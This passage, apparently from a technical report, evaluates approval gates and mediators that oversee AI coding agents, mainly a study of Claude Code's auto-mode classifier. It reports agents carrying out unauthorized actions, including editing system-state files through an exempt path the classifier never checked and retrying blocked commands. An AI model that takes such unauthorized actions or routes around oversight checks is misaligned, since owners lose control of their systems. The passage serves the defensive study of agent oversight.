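Of the 142 unauthorized actions, 115 (81%) went ahead. This rate is not comparable to the 17% Anthropic had reported for overeager actions in real use, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. The gate had a small effect on whole tasks. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely without the gate and 32.8% with it.

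The classifier did not check file edits, which made up 37% of all the changes. When the usual command was missing, the agent edited the file that kept track of the jobs or stored objects because this was the most direct way left to do what the user had asked. It was not trying to avoid the classifier. File edits are exempt on the assumption that files in a project are source code, but some of these files controlled the state of a system. The same could happen at the firm if the worker's project directory contained the spreadsheet that a nightly script uses to pay bills.

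Closing this gap would not have been enough. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it examined (70%), more than the 51 unauthorized edits that went through unexamined. If it had examined those edits too and made mistakes at the same rate, the overall share of unauthorized actions allowed would have fallen only from 81% to 70%.

Part of the reason may be the classifier's limited input. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the tool calls but leaves out the agent's reasoning and the tools' results, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. The classifier therefore has no list of who owns which job. A mediator in the harness could have this information, but a designer may have good reasons to withhold it. Ji and colleagues also found that the classifier caught unauthorized changes to many items more often than precise changes to one, although the mix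 of tasks explains part of this difference.

The study covers one model and simulated systems, and Anthropic can change the classifier at any time. But the exemption seems to have lasted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approvals for coding agents, used a version of Claude Code from about six months later and reports that permitted file operations in the working directory still skip the classifier. The exemption also matters to more people now because, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan for sessions opened in a terminal or the VS Code editor. A project's settings file cannot switch this mode on, which makes it harder for an untrusted project to set its own level of supervision.

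### Why shadow mode does not show prevention

A firm that installs a new mediator may first run it in shadow mode. The mediator decides on every action and records the decision, but all actions go ahead. This is an easy way to find out how much ordinary work the policy would refuse, and the firm can correct the rules before they interrupt anyone.

A shadow-mode record does not show that the mediator can prevent anything. In shadow mode, an action takes effect whether the decision was "allow" or "deny", so the record looks the same whether or not the tool would have waited for the decision. Deng and colleagues found workflows in which a rejection changed nothing, and a shadow record of those workflows would not have revealed the problem. Actions on unmediated paths leave no entry in either shadow mode or normal operation.

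Refusals also change what an agent does next. In the Claude Code study, the agent often retried blocked commands one at a time, which increased both the number of actions and the number of wrong refusals. Shadow-mode records don't contain such retries because shadow mode doesn't refuse any actions.

A test has to include real refusals. Before each run, Toyoda and colleagues sent the control an action that its policy had to refuse, and continued only if the control blocked the action and recorded the refusal. During the run, they counted a refusal as effective only if the kernel's sensor showed no trace of the action.

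### Delay and refused work

Mediators slow agents down and sometimes stop work that the owner wanted. The available measurements come from different tasks and use different metrics, so they give only a rough idea of how large these effects are.

| System | Added delay | Wanted work refused |
|---|---|---|
| SoundGate | About 1 ms per write | None in the customer-service tasks |
| Broker, on the container system Kubernetes | 28.2 ms (median) | See below |
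| Broker, on Amazon's cloud | 136.9 ms (median) | See below |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Not measured | 22 of 111 authorized actions |

Most of the broker's delay came from looking up the current state of the system and obtaining a temporary credential. Checking the certificate took less than a third of a millisecond. He and Yu estimate that a firewall change on Amazon's cloud takes 222 milliseconds with the broker and 85 without it. The added delay would hardly matter to an agent that changes a firewall a few times a day, but it would rule the broker out for systems that have to react within microseconds. The broker could handle at most 240 requests a second on Amazon's cloud, because Amazon limits how quickly it issues credentials.

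Blocking authorized work is probably the larger problem. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier blocked 32% of the authorized actions it examined. Many of the blocked actions were restarts of important services. The classifier was stricter on important systems, where it blocked more unauthorized actions but also 35% of authorized ones, compared with 9% on less important systems. Users who see this many wrong refusals may well switch the gate off.

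The broker refuses requests for a different reason. In its strictest setting, it rejects a request if anything relevant has changed since the approval, even a firewall's description. In a simulation where other programs were making changes at the same time, it rejected 4.2% of requests for this reason. The agent can apply for a new certificate, so the work may only be delayed. An owner can also allow small differences, but then somebody has to decide which ones are harmless, and a mistake could let through a request that was safe when the service approved it but no longer is.
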